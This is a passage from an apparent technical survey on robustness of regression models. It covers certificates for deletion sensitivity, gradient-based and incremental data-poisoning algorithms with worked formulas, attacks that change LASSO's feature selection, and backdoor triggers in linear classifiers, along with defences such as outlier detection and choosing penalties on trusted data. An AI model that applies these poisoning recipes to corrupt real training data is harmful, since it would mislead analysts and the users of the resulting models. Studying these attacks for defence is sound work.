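Ruling out smaller sets requires a certificate, a proven lower bound on the number of deletions. Moitra and Rohatgi obtain one by giving each row a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 instead of either keeping or deleting it. The least total weight that must be removed is never more than the smallest number of rows that must be deleted, so any lower bound on that weight is also a lower bound on the number of rows. If coefficient j is zero and the other coefficients are known, the residuals rᵢ are fixed. The optimality condition Σwᵢrᵢxᵢ = 0 is then linear in the weights, so a linear program can find the least weight to remove. The search is therefore over values of the other coefficients instead of sets of rows.

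This helps only when there are few coefficients. With d features and n rows, Moitra and Rohatgi's exact algorithm takes time of order n to a power proportional to d³. A faster version takes roughly nᵈ time and is accurate to within a small fraction of n, provided that no linear fit passes almost exactly through many of the rows. In practice, they certified regressions with two or three features. For 116 of 156 two-feature regressions on the Boston data, their upper and lower bounds were within a factor of two of each other. Deleting ten tracts could overturn some conclusions, while others would hold even if more than half the tracts were deleted.

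For a randomised trial with one treatment and no other features, Freund and Hopkins give an exact method that takes time proportional to n log n. The coefficient is the average outcome of the treated group minus that of the control group. The best way to lower it with k deletions is to remove the highest outcomes among the treated and the lowest among the controls, so the algorithm only has to try each way of dividing k between the groups. On the seven loan trials, it proved that summed influence scores had already found the smallest set in five. In the other two, the smallest set had 13 rows instead of 14 for Bosnia and 15 instead of 16 for Mongolia.

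The general methods usually certified nothing on real data with more than two or three features. On a simulated dataset with four features and 1,000 rows, the best certified lower bound was 102 deletions, while the smallest set found had 409 rows.

Rubinstein and Hopkins (2024), in *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, made certificates practical for hundreds of features. They split the exact formula for a deletion's effect into the sum of the influence scores and a correction. Sorting the scores gives the largest possible sum. The correction is at most the product of three quantities, each of which depends on the maximum length of a sum of k vectors chosen from a list of n. To bound that length from above, the algorithm adds up each vector's k largest dot products with the vectors on the list, then adds the k largest of these totals and takes the square root.

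The resulting bounds hold for any dataset. They are nearly exact if the features have no very heavy tails, the noise is normal, and both d and k are small enough relative to n. Categorical features need a separate algorithm, because deleting every row in a category makes XᵀX impossible to invert. That algorithm first regresses out the category, then bounds the change in the coefficient for each way of dividing the deletions among categories.

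The table compares its certificates with the smallest sets found by summed scores or stepwise deletion. Rubinstein and Hopkins used slightly fewer rows than Broderick and colleagues, so some counts differ from those given earlier.

| Regression | Rows | Features | Smallest known set | Certified minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth figures of dictatorships | 3,895 | 209 | 110 | 29 |
| Transfers, better-off neighbours, first period | 4,543 | 18 | 5 | 5 |
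| Transfers, better-off neighbours, third period | 4,191 | 18 | 26 | 20 |
| Transfers, poor households, third period | 10,368 | 18 | 555 | 178 |
| Medicaid lottery, not in poor health | 23,361 | 18 | 149 | 40 |

The computation took between 4 seconds and about 9 minutes per regression on a single processor core. Memory is the tighter limit, because the algorithm stores three tables with n² entries each, which restricts it to about 30,000 rows. For the Medicaid data, the smallest known sets are still between 3.3 and 3.8 times the certified minimum. *Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) gives a more theoretical analysis of how deletions affect least squares when the data come from almost any distribution.

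These certificates give a defender only limited protection. They cover least squares, but Rubinstein and Hopkins list logistic regression and LASSO as open problems. The certificates also don't cover added points, and one unrestricted added point can move a least-squares fit to any target. A defender also can't use them to undo an earlier attack, because restoring rows that were deleted before the defender received the data would amount to adding points.

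### Do chosen deletions count against an honest finding?

Anyone who prepares a dataset can choose which rows to drop, and can often give a plausible reason for each. Broderick and colleagues note that fragile results are more vulnerable to such selective analysis, even if unintentional. The implications of fragility are less clear when nobody chose the deletions.

The argument for taking this sensitivity seriously is that real samples are not random. Surveyors fail to find some households, other households refuse to answer, and some answers get lost. The people a policy will affect also differ from the people in the study. Broderick and colleagues argue that if changing less than 1% of the sample could reverse a conclusion, readers should be less confident that the conclusion applies elsewhere. Freund and Hopkins add that a small influential set may reveal something real, such as a benefit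 that only a small part of the population receives.

Deleting a worst-case set of rows, chosen by looking at the outcomes, is very different from losing data in the ordinary way. Deleting a random 1% of the rows typically moves a coefficient by about a tenth of a standard error. With 23,000 rows and normally distributed scores, deleting the worst 1% moves it by four standard errors, or 40 times as far. Accidental gaps would do similar damage only if they depended on treatment and outcome together. For example, losing the most profitable households from only one arm of a loan trial could move the coefficient that far, but the effects of losing them equally from both arms would mostly cancel out.

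Some of the most striking examples add little to what the standard error showed. The Mexican loan estimate was less than one standard error from zero, so its sign was uncertain even with every household included. The Medicaid results are more informative because most were highly significant, and readers might have taken their signs as settled.

*Testing Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2025) gives a way to distinguish ordinary fragility from suspicious fragility. Every dataset has a most influential set of points, and its effect will be large because it is the maximum over so many candidates. The paper derives how large that maximum should be for least squares under random sampling. It follows an extreme-value distribution when the data are light-tailed or the sets grow with the sample. When the data are heavy-tailed and the set size is fixed, huge values are much more common.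 An analyst can then test whether the observed influence is excessive. A result that fails the test depends on a few rows more than chance would explain, which is a better reason to inspect those rows than a small deletion count alone.

Broderick and colleagues suggest reporting the deletion counts next to the standard errors and treating a fragile result as less likely to hold in somewhat different populations, rather than discarding it. It is also unproven that a sturdy result is more likely to hold in those populations. Rubinstein and Hopkins find the idea appealing but list a rigorous link between certificates and performance on new data as an open question.

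## Algorithms that search for poison points

An attacker who adds or alters rows can place each poison point anywhere the budget allows, whereas one who only deletes rows has a finite number of choices. When there are several poison points, or limits on their values, there is usually no formula for the best positions. The attacker can then start with some points and improve them in small steps, or add points one at a time until the fitted model is close to the target.

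### Differentiating through the fitted model

To improve a poison point, the attacker needs to know how ½‖β̂ − β*‖² changes with the point's features x and response y. The point affects this quantity only through the fitted coefficients β̂. Logistic regression has no closed-form formula for β̂, but the attacker can still find its derivative with respect to x and y by differentiating the optimality condition.

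Let F(β, x) be the gradient of the fitting objective on all the data, clean and poisoned, with the penalty included. The fitted coefficients satisfy F(β̂, x) = 0. When x changes slightly, β̂ has to change as well to keep F at zero. The implicit function theorem guarantees that β̂ is locally a smooth function of x if F is smooth and its matrix of derivatives with respect to β has an inverse. This matrix is the Hessian H of the poisoned fitting objective, which always has an inverse when λ > 0. Differentiating F(β̂(x), x) = 0 gives the formula behind the refitting search with influence functions:

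H (∂β̂/∂x) + ∂F/∂x = 0, or ∂β̂/∂x = −H⁻¹ (∂F/∂x).

By the chain rule, the gradient that the attacker needs is

**∇ₓ ½‖β̂ − β*‖² = (∂F/∂x)ᵀu, with u = H⁻¹(β* − β̂).**

The vector u is the same for every poison point, so the attacker solves only one system of linear equations per step. The matrix ∂F/∂x involves only the point's own loss. For ridge regression, the point contributes −rx to F, where r = y − xᵀβ̂ is its residual. For logistic regression with classes +1 and −1, it contributes −(1 − p)yx, where p is the probability that the fitted model assigns to the point's own class. Differentiating these terms gives the table below, in which the sums cover both clean and poison points.

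| | Ridge regression | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| H | Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI | Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)xᵢxᵢᵀ + λI |
| Gradient for the features | −ru + (xᵀu)β̂ | −(1 − p)yu + p(1 − p)(xᵀu)β̂ |
| Derivative for the response | −xᵀu | none, since y is a class |

The attacker moves each point against its gradient. As in the influence-function search, the gradient's first term moves the features in the direction that best shifts the coefficients, and the second accounts for the change in the model's prediction at the point. A class label cannot change in small steps, but the attacker can estimate the effect of flipping it. Switching a label from −1 to +1 changes the point's pull on the coefficients by exactly x, so to first order the switch lowers ½‖β̂ − β*‖² by xᵀu.

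In the earlier one-feature model, with XᵀX = 10 and a clean coefficient of 1, the poison point (2, −6) gives β̂ = −0.143. Suppose the target is −0.5. Then H = 14, u = −0.0255 and r = −5.71. The gradient is −0.138 for the feature x and 0.051 for the response y, so the attacker should raise x and lower y.

### The search loop

The complete search has five steps:

1. **Fit** the model to the clean data and the current poison points.
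2. **Differentiate:** solve Hu = β* − β̂ for u, then compute each poison point's gradient from the table.
3. **Move** each poison point a short distance against its gradient.
4. **Project** any point that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted values.
5. **Refit** the model, and return to step 2 unless the distance to β* has stopped falling.

Mei and Zhu use this method with shrinking steps. The regression attack by Jagielski and colleagues moves one point at a time, tries several step lengths along the gradient, and refits before moving the next point. Their attack maximises prediction error, so β̂ − β* in the formula for u becomes the gradient of that error with respect to the coefficients, and the rest of the derivation stays the same.

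An attacker who edits existing records may want to keep the edits small. Mei and Zhu handle this by minimising

½‖β̂ − β*‖² + (c/2)‖X − X₀‖²,

where X₀ holds the original features and the last term adds up the squared changes to every entry. Each record's gradient then gains the term c(x − x₀), which pulls the record back toward its original features x₀.

### Removing a word from a spam filter

Mei and Zhu's logistic regression experiment used 4,601 emails, each described by the frequencies of 57 words and characters. The target, described earlier, had a coefficient of zero for "credit" and nearly unchanged values for the others. The attacker could edit the features of any email. The fitting software multiplied the losses by 0.01 instead of scaling the penalty, which is equivalent to λ = 100 here.

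The search quickly reduced the distance to the target coefficients to zero. Mei and Zhu measured effort in proportion to the sum of squared changes. The attack scored 232 on this measure, compared with 390 for deleting "credit" from every email, which is how they obtained the target. The search reached the same coefficients with less effort by lowering the frequency of "credit" in spam and raising it in ordinary email, so that the word no longer distinguished the two.

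The reduction of about 40% is in the total size of the edits, not the number of emails edited. The measure squares each change, so many small changes can add up to less than a few large ones. Mei and Zhu set no limit on how many emails the attacker could edit or on the edited values, so the search could lower a word's frequency below zero, which is impossible in a real email. An attacker who had to write plausible emails, or who controlled only some of them, would have fewer options.

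A second experiment attacked a linear support vector machine that classified wines as better or worse from 11 chemical measurements. The attacker wanted alcohol to look like the only feature related to quality. They got target coefficients by training a model on labels that depended only on alcohol content, then searched for changes to the measurements of the 1,600 wines that would produce those coefficients with the true labels. The search succeeded with an effort of 370. A simpler attack, which changed each wine's measurements just enough to give it zero loss under the target model, needed an effort of 515.

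An attacker who can change only the responses doesn't need a search to poison least squares. Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the responses, β̂ⱼ = Σ aᵢyᵢ, with weights aᵢ that depend only on the features. The edit with the smallest sum of squared changes alters each response in proportion to its weight. The edit with the smallest sum of absolute changes alters only the response with the largest weight. In the Lake Mendota example, the weights grow with a year's distance from 1950, so the first attack tilts the whole record and the second changes only the count for 2000.

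### Local optima, starting points and cost

A gradient search can stop at a local optimum, where no small permitted move helps but a distant position would be better. In ridge regression, the limits on the points cause most of these local optima. If the attacker can vary the features and response freely, the derivative with respect to the response is zero only when xᵀu = 0, and the gradient with respect to the features then reduces to −ru. The search can therefore stop only at the target (u = 0) or where every poison point has zero residual. An attacker should avoid starting with points that lie exactly on the fitted model.

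Limits on the feature and response create additional points where a search can stop short of the target. Suppose that in the one-feature example the response is fixed at −6, the feature must stay between −10 and 10, and the target is −0.5. A search that starts at x = 0 moves right and reaches the target at x = 3.55. One that starts at x = −3 moves left, because this also lowers the coefficient at first, and stops at x = −10 with a coefficient of 0.64. If the response can also vary between −6 and 6, a search from the same start, (−3, −6), reaches the target near (−7.5, 5.75) by taking small steps in both values.

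In logistic regression, the gradient for a poison point's features contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the point's class. A point with p = 99.9% therefore barely moves. Even without limits on the features, the search can stop short of the target when p is about 78% at every poison point. A point's contribution along the coefficient vector is largest at this probability, so this can happen when the attacker has too few points to reach the target.

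In experiments by Jagielski and colleagues, the starting point strongly affected the search's results. They started from randomly chosen training records and replaced each response y, scaled to run from 0 to 1, with either 1 − y or 1 − y rounded to 0 or 1. For LASSO on house prices with a poisoning rate of 20%, otherwise identical searches ended with a mean squared error of 0.052 when they started from 1 − y and 0.172 when they started from the rounded value. Nearly all of their best attacks used the rounded value. More elaborate ways of choosing the initial features did not significantly improve on random choice.

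A simpler attack uses no search. It draws random points with the same mean and covariance as the training data, rounds each feature to an end of its permitted range, and sets each response to the endpoint that gives the larger loss. In tests it was usually weaker than the attacks that search, but for LASSO on loan data it did 11% more damage than the best of them. That search had therefore missed a better set of points within the same limits. Running a search from several starting points and keeping the best result reduces this risk but doesn't guarantee finding the best set.

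Most of the computation goes into refitting the model and solving for u. With d features, forming H takes time proportional to (n + k)d², and solving the equations takes time proportional to d³. Each poison point's gradient then takes time proportional only to d. On the house data, which had 275 features, the search by Jagielski and colleagues took 337 seconds for ridge regression and 408 seconds for LASSO, while the random attack took about a tenth of a second. Gradient cancelling avoids refitting during the search by holding the coefficients at β*.

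### Adding one point at a time

*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, by Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, presents an attack that never moves a point after adding it. Each round has three steps:

1. Fit the model to the clean data and the poison points added so far, which gives β̂.
2. Find the permitted point (x, y) with the largest loss difference, ℓ(β̂; x, y) − ℓ(β*; x, y).
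3. Add this point to the training data.

The attack chooses a point that the target model β* fits much better than the current model β̂ does, so adding it raises the current model's training loss more than the target's. When β̂ is already close to β*, the difference in loss at the point is approximately ∇ℓ(β*; x, y)ᵀ(β̂ − β*). The attack then picks the point whose negative gradient at β* has the largest component in the direction from β̂ to β*.

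For example, the earlier logistic regression data has 100 points at x = 1, half in each class. If the target coefficient is 0.5 and features can range from 0 to 3, the attack first adds points labelled +1 at x = 3. As the coefficient grows, the attack adds points closer to x = 2.6, the best position for reaching this target exactly. After 22 points, the smallest number that can reach the target, the coefficient is 0.50 to two decimal places. Without the limit on the features, the first step would have no solution, because the loss difference keeps growing as x increases, even though very distant points hardly move the coefficient.

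The attacker doesn't need to choose the number of points in advance. They can stop when the budget runs out, when the largest loss difference is small enough, or when the model has the desired accuracy.

### Why the incremental attack converges

The proof treats the attack as a repeated game. In each round, the learner chooses a model, the attacker then reveals a data point, and the learner incurs the model's loss on that point. The learner always chooses the model with the lowest total loss so far, a strategy called follow the leader. Refitting on the clean data and all earlier poison points implements this strategy, with the clean data as the first round.

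The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single model in hindsight. When the loss is convex and cannot change too steeply, and the penalty is strongly convex, as a ridge penalty is, the regret after k rounds grows no faster than log k. The target model cannot do better than the best model in hindsight, so its total loss is lower than the learner's by at most the regret. The target starts with a fixed disadvantage because it fits the clean data worse than the clean model does. In every later round, the attacker picks the point where the target's loss is furthest below the learner's. The sum of these gaps cannot exceed the fixed disadvantage plus the regret, so their average shrinks at least as fast as (log k)/k, and at least one of the learner's models has a gap no larger than that average.

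This bound is on losses, while the abstract gives a distance that shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. The loss bound implies the same rate for distance, up to a logarithmic factor. Suya and colleagues average the losses, so their penalty strength c corresponds to λ = c(n + k), which grows with every added point. If the fitted coefficients are a distance δ from the target, the total fitting objective at the target is at least c(n + k)δ²/2 above its minimum. The regret argument limits this excess to a constant plus a multiple of log k, so δ is at most a multiple of √((log k)/k) for large k. Halving the distance bound thus takes roughly four times as many points.

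The guarantee applies only to targets that the learner could obtain from some training set. With averaged losses, the earlier cap on the coefficients of a penalised logistic regression becomes ‖β‖² ≤ 0.2785/c, and adding data does not raise it. Step 2 is also less reliable for logistic regression, because the loss difference can have several local maxima. Suya and colleagues search for the largest one from random starts, and show that similar guarantees hold if the difference found is always at least a fixed fraction of the true maximum.

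### A lower bound from rival models

The same comparison of losses gives a minimum number of poison points. To be the fitted model, β* must have a total objective at least as low as that of every rival β. Let J be the fitting objective on the clean data, penalty included. If the rival does better on the clean data, the poison points must make up the difference J(β*) − J(β), and each can contribute no more than the largest loss difference between the two models. With summed losses and a fixed λ, this means

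**k ≥ [J(β*) − J(β)] / max ℓ(β; x, y) − ℓ(β*; x, y),**

where the maximum applies to the whole loss difference and covers all permitted points. Every rival gives a valid bound, so the attacker or a defender can try many and keep the highest. The models that the incremental attack fits along the way are convenient rivals. A slightly shortened copy of β* is another. For logistic regression with unrestricted features, it gives the earlier limit β*ᵀG/0.2785 as the amount of shortening approaches zero.

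Suya and colleagues calculated bounds only for linear support vector machines, for which they could find the largest loss difference exactly. On census data, they attacked three groups of low-income people, trying to make the model classify everyone in them as high-income. The attack used 1,866, 2,097 and 2,163 points, and the lower bounds for the resulting models were 1,667, 1,831 and 1,863, so no attack could have produced those models with many fewer points. The gap was proportionally wider for image data. In one test on pictures of dogs and fish, the attack used 169 points and the lower bound was 83.

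### Comparison with the KKT attack

The main earlier method is the KKT attack, which Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2021) first posted in 2018. It is named after the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, a general form of the optimality condition. The attacker tries to satisfy this condition at the target with copies of two distinct points, one in each class. The attacker has to set the number of copies in advance and repeat the whole calculation to try a different number.

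Suya and colleagues gave both attacks the same targets and the same number of points. The table shows some of their results for logistic regression. The census rows give accuracy on the attacked group, where the clean model scored 100%. The other rows give overall test accuracy. The clean model scored 99.1% on the digits 1 and 7, and 98.5% on the dog and fish pictures.

| Data | Clean examples | Points added | Accuracy after KKT attack | Accuracy after incremental attack | Target model's accuracy |
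|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, group 1 | 15,682 | 2,005 | 24.3% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Census, group 2 | 15,682 | 1,630 | 95.8% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Census, group 3 | 15,682 | 2,428 | 60.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 3,907 | 97.1% | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Dogs and fish | 1,800 | 181 | 99.5% | 72.5% | 67.3% |

The KKT attack failed badly on some of these tasks, and even raised accuracy slightly on the dog and fish pictures. Suya and colleagues explain that its optimisation problem becomes highly non-convex for logistic loss. The attack is also designed to produce the target exactly, which is often impossible with the number of points available, while the incremental attack only has to come close.

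The loss function accounts for much of the gap. The KKT and incremental attacks were about equally good at lowering overall accuracy on linear support vector machines, where the problem that the KKT attack has to solve is easier. In the hardest test on digits, the KKT attack reduced accuracy to 82.7%, and the incremental attack reduced it to 85.9%.

Accuracy is an indirect measure for an attacker who cares about coefficients. Suya and colleagues also tracked the Euclidean distance to the target. For the support vector machine and the first census group, the incremental attack's final distance was less than 2% of the KKT attack's. In their logistic regression tests, the incremental attack steadily approached the target, while the KKT attack did not do so reliably.

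These attacks required full knowledge of the training set and many poison points. The attacker added 10 to 16 points per 100 clean examples for the census groups and 30 per 100 for the digits. Each added point required another fit of the model, for a total of 3,907 fits on the digits. Adding two copies of the chosen point in each round halved the running time on the digits and lowered the attack's success rate by at most 0.7%.

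### The best placement of several points

The incremental attack may converge to its target without making the best use of a fixed number of points. It is a greedy method that chooses each point without planning for later ones and never revises its choices. *Mathematical Foundations of Poisoning Attacks on Linear Regression over Cumulative Distribution Functions* (Sato, Aumüller and Matsui, 2026) compares greedy and optimal attacks in a setting simple enough for the optimum to be found. The attacker in that setting tries to maximise the mean squared error of the fitted line, not to reach chosen coefficients.

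The setting is a learned index, which a database uses to find records quickly. A linear regression with one feature predicts a key's rank, which is its position in the sorted list of keys. Inserting a false key raises the rank of every larger key by one, so a single poison point changes the responses of many clean records. The attacker can choose any unused whole number between the smallest and largest real keys.

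Sato and colleagues prove that the best single false key is always next to a real one. As the false key moves across a gap between two real keys, the error may rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise, so it is always highest at an end of the gap. A gradient search would therefore tend to stop at an end of the gap it started in, even if a false key in another gap would cause more error.

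When an attack adds several false keys, each key in the best set is provably next to a real key or connected to one by an unbroken run of other false keys. A block of false keys isolated in the middle of a gap is never optimal, because moving the whole block one way or the other increases the error. With 50 real keys in a range of about 1,000 and five false keys, this reduces the number of sets to check from about six trillion to at most 88 million.

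The best set of poison keys does not always include the best single key. For the real keys 2, 11, 13, 19, 32, 36 and 39, the greedy attack inserts 12 and then 10, but the best pair is 37 and 38. In 3,000 small cases for which Sato and colleagues could calculate the optimum, the greedy attack still achieved at least 93% of the maximum error. For sets of 1,000 keys, they instead calculated an upper bound on the error. The bound was at most 1.25 times the error from the greedy attack, and 1.03 times on average.

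They also tested sets of at most three blocks, with one next to the smallest key, one next to the largest, and one in between. The best such set matched the true optimum in all 3,000 small cases, but they constructed other examples where it does not.

The theorems don't show where to place points to give the regression line a chosen slope. A set of keys that maximises the error may change the slope very little, because the error also grows when the relationship between keys and ranks becomes less linear.

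## How penalties and feature selection change the attack

With a ridge penalty, the matrix A in the update formula is (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹. In the one-feature example, XᵀX is 10, the unpenalised coefficient is 1 and the attacker adds the point (2, −6). With λ = 10, A falls from 0.1 to 0.05 and the clean coefficient falls from 1 to 0.5. The point's residual is then −6 − 1 = −7, h is 0.2, and the coefficient changes by

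0.05 × 2 × (−7)/1.2 = −0.583.

The new coefficient is −0.083. Without a penalty, the same point moved the coefficient by −1.143, about twice as far. But the penalty had also halved the coefficient the attacker had to overcome, so the sign still flips. With a single feature, no ridge penalty can prevent the sign flip, because the poisoned coefficient is Σxᵢyᵢ/(Σxᵢ² + λ) and λ affects only its size.

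### Protection where the data are thin

With several features, the penalty has the most effect in directions where the clean data vary little. Take a direction that is an eigenvector of XᵀX, and let S be the sum of the clean records' squared components along it. Suppose the attacker adds k copies of a point whose features have length s in that direction. By the update formula, the new fit closes this fraction of the gap between the clean model's prediction at the point and the attacker's response:

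**ks² / (S + λ + ks²).**

A penalty of 10 makes little difference if S is 1,000 but a large one if S is 1. In the earlier example with two correlated features, S is 19 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1). Without a penalty, a poisoned point with residual r moves each coefficient seven times as far at (1, −1) as at (1, 1). With λ = 10, it moves each coefficient by 0.077r at (1, −1) and 0.032r at (1, 1), so the ratio falls to 2.4.

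The penalty also biases the coefficients, because it shrinks real effects in the same directions. It keeps only S/(S + λ) of the unpenalised component along each direction. Suppose only the first of the two features affects the response, with a coefficient of 1, and there is no noise. Ridge regression with λ = 10 gives coefficients of 0.37 and 0.28, so a reader would think that both features matter about equally. The data distinguish the two features only along (1, −1), and the penalty keeps just 9% of that component. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, adds up these fractions to measure how flexibly a model can fit its data. In this example, the penalty lowers the total from 2 to 0.75.

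### Choosing λ from poisoned data

Analysts often choose λ by cross-validation. They fit the model to part of the data, test it on the rest, and keep the λ with the smallest error. If the data contain poison points, both parts usually contain some of them.

Suppose an analyst splits the data of a one-feature model into two halves. In each half, the clean records have a sum of squares of 5 and a coefficient of 1, and the attacker has added one copy of (2, −6). Each half then gives an unpenalised coefficient of −7/9, or −0.78. This coefficient also best predicts the other half, so cross-validation selects λ = 0 and the poison has its full effect. An analyst who tested on clean records instead would choose the strongest penalty available, because the true coefficient is 1 and a penalty can only move the estimate from −0.78 towards 0. Testing on clean records can therefore prevent the sign flip,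 but no choice of λ recovers the true coefficient.

An attacker can also raise λ to hide an effect. If one half of the data contains (2, −6) and the other contains (2, 6), the unpenalised coefficient is 0.56 on the full data. But it is −0.78 on one half and 1.89 on the other, so a model fitted to either half predicts the other badly. Cross-validation then selects the strongest penalty, which shrinks the coefficient toward zero. This works only if the two points land in different halves.

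Most attacks on penalised models treat λ as fixed. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues studied a defender who chooses λ using a small set of trusted records, and an attacker who knows those records and the defender's method. At each step of the search, the researchers moved the poison points to raise the loss on the trusted records and moved λ to lower it. The paper builds on *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks* (2020), which analysed the same kind of attack.

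They tested this on logistic regression with three pairs of image classes: the digits 0 and 8, trousers and pullovers, and aeroplanes and frogs. The attacker replaced up to 35% of the 5,000 images in each training set, and the defender had 500 or 1,000 trusted images. Error rose sharply when the model had no penalty, and also when λ had been chosen by cross-validation on clean data. A large fixed penalty limited the damage but made the model less accurate when there was no attack. When the defender chose λ using the trusted images, the model did well in both cases. With no attack it was about as accurate as the unpenalised model, and under a strong attack it was about as robust as the heavily penalised one. The chosen λ rose with the number of poison points and then levelled off.

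Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that experiments with a fixed λ make penalised models look more vulnerable than they are. This applies only to defenders who have trusted records with which to choose λ. More trusted records did not always help, because the attacker used them too. A smaller trusted set gave lower test error on the digits and clothing but higher error on the aeroplanes and frogs. The search for an attack guarantees only a local solution, so a stronger attack may exist.

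These attacks were designed only to raise error, but they also changed which features had the largest coefficients. The overlap with the clean model's top features fell as the share of poison points grew, and it fell further in models trained without a penalty.

### Changing which features LASSO selects

An attacker can target LASSO's choice of features instead of the size of a coefficient. LASSO leaves a feature out when the gradient of the unpenalized loss, taken with that feature's coefficient at zero, has magnitude λ or less. The attacker therefore lowers this magnitude to λ or below to remove a feature, or raises it above λ to add one.

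In the one-feature example with λ = 5, LASSO gives a clean coefficient of (10 − 5)/10 = 0.5. After the attacker adds (2, −6), the pull at zero is 10 − 12 = −2. Its magnitude is less than λ, so the coefficient becomes exactly zero. The point that reverses the sign under ridge regression removes the feature under LASSO. Features near the threshold are the easiest to change. If the pull on an unused feature is 4.9, one point that adds 0.2 is enough to select it.

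In *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?*, Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2015) attacked LASSO, ridge regression and the elastic net, which combines the LASSO and ridge penalties. The models classified PDF files as malicious or harmless from how often each of 114 keywords appeared. Each training set had 300 files, and the attacker added up to 75 more. The attack held the labels of the poison points constant and searched for feature values that would raise the model's fitting objective on the clean data.

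With 75 poison points, LASSO's classification error rose from 2% to about 20%, and the other two methods did slightly better. Poisoning that copied random files and flipped their labels did much less damage. The attack was about as effective when the attacker used a substitute dataset.

Feature selection was more fragile than accuracy. Xiao and colleagues compared each model's 30 largest coefficients before and after the attack, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. With less than 5% poison points, the index for LASSO fell almost to zero, the level at which only about eight of the 30 features would still match. Ridge regression was more stable, which Xiao and colleagues attribute partly to its spreading weight more evenly across features. They conclude that an attacker can control the selection almost arbitrarily, but their experiments show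 only that an attacker can disrupt it, because they did not try to make LASSO select particular features.

They also chose λ using clean data and kept it fixed. When Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose λ using trusted records, the LASSO and ridge penalties reduced the damage to logistic regression by similar amounts.

In a later reply, *Attack Strength vs. Detectability Dilemma in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Frederickson, Moore and colleagues (2018) argued that such poison points are easy to find. They observed that the search tends to push points to the edge of the permitted range. They attacked LASSO on data about spam, credit applications and votes in the US Congress, then mixed two poison points from each attack with 40 genuine records. Three of the four standard outlier detectors they tried scored the poison points highest on every dataset.

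Frederickson and colleagues then changed the attack to keep each poison point within a set distance of its nearest genuine record. Most of the new points no longer had the highest scores, but they also did less damage. On a simulated dataset of 50 records, one unrestricted point lowered accuracy from 96% to 88%, while one that stayed close enough to avoid detection lowered it only to about 94%. They did not test the PDF data, where a cap on keyword counts already limited how extreme a point could be.

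### Suppressing one coefficient and promoting another

Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of LASSO Based Feature Selection*, gave the attacker a more precise goal. The attacker edits existing records to shrink some coefficients and enlarge others while leaving the rest alone, by minimising

½ [Σ β̂ᵢ² over coefficients to suppress − Σ β̂ᵢ² over coefficients to promote + w Σ (change)² over the rest],

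where w sets how much the attacker cares about the other coefficients.

The kink in LASSO's objective makes this harder than the same attack on ridge regression. A small edit usually leaves a zero coefficient at zero, so a gradient search gets no information about how to bring that feature in. Li and colleagues replace the kink with a smooth approximation that becomes sharper as a parameter t increases. The coefficients then respond to changes in the responses at the rate

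(XᵀX + D)⁻¹Xᵀ,

where D is a diagonal matrix. It works like a separate ridge penalty for each feature, very large for coefficients near zero and close to zero for the others. The coefficients near zero still move slightly, which gives the search a direction to follow.

In a simulated test with 30 records and 50 features, Li and colleagues changed only the responses, by a vector of length 5. This shrank one randomly chosen coefficient and enlarged another while hardly changing the rest. The attack was much less effective when they instead limited the sum of the absolute changes to 5. Its objective ended slightly above zero, so the gain from the enlarged coefficient did not outweigh the other terms. Also editing the features, with a separate limit of 5, lowered the objective to −0.229, which implies an enlarged coefficient of at least 0.68.

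Another experiment used LASSO to predict the octane rating of petrol from its spectrum at 401 wavelengths, with 60 samples. The attack suppressed two important coefficients, kept two others nearly unchanged, and brought in two wavelengths that LASSO had not selected before the attack. The model's R² on test samples, the share of the variation in octane that it explained, fell from 0.979 to 0.694. Anyone who checked predictions on clean samples would have noticed the attack, even though some coefficients looked normal. The data favoured the attacker, because the intensities at different wavelengths are highly correlated and many sets of wavelengths can carry similar information.

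### How the poisoned fraction and the penalty combine

Granziol's 2026 paper studies clusters of identical poison points in kernel ridge regression, which extends ridge regression to nonlinear models. It assumes that the clean data have a negligible effect at the poisoned input. For a linear model, this means S = 0 in the formula above, so the model's prediction there is the attacker's response times

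ks² / (λ + ks²).

The prediction first grows in proportion to the number of copies, then levels off at the attacker's response. It reaches half of that response when k = λ/s². With λ = 100 and s = 2, this takes 25 copies, and reaching 90% takes 225. Doubling λ doubles both numbers but does not change the value at which the prediction levels off.

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, include the clean data and use random matrix theory, which describes how large matrices of random numbers behave. They consider n records with d random features that have no relation to the labels, +1 and −1. The attacker picks a fraction θ of the records, all labelled −1, adds the same trigger vector of length s to each, and changes their labels to +1. The paper averages the losses, so λ here is n times its penalty strength. When n is much larger than d, the average score of a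 new input with the trigger is

θs² / (1 + λ/n + θs²).

This is the general formula with k = θn and S = n. The published version is twice as large, which must be a mistake because it would make the coefficient vector's component along the trigger longer than the whole vector, whose length the paper calculates correctly. The paper also finds that changing θ affects this component far more than changing λ does.

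A stronger penalty always lowers the average score, but it can still help the attacker. A triggered input is classified as +1 if its score is positive. Scores vary because the fitted model also has random coefficients on the other features, and the penalty reduces this variation by shrinking those coefficients too. Suppose there are 13 features per 1,000 records, 1% of the records are poisoned and the trigger has length 5. With the average corrected, the formulas imply that the attack succeeds on 95.0% of triggered inputs without a penalty and on 97.8% as the penalty becomes very strong. A stronger penalty therefore hurts an attacker who wants a large coefficient, but may help one who only needs the score to have the right sign.

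Granziol and Flynn found the same tendency in neural networks trained on small photographs, where a weaker penalty made lightly poisoned models harder to attack. They also tested a linear classifier of handwritten digits. They added a small cross to 10% of the images of digits other than 0 and relabelled them as 0. The cross then made the poisoned model misclassify 79.8% of the images that both it and a clean model otherwise got right, while overall accuracy fell only from 88.2% to 87.8%.

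### When clean data strengthen the poison

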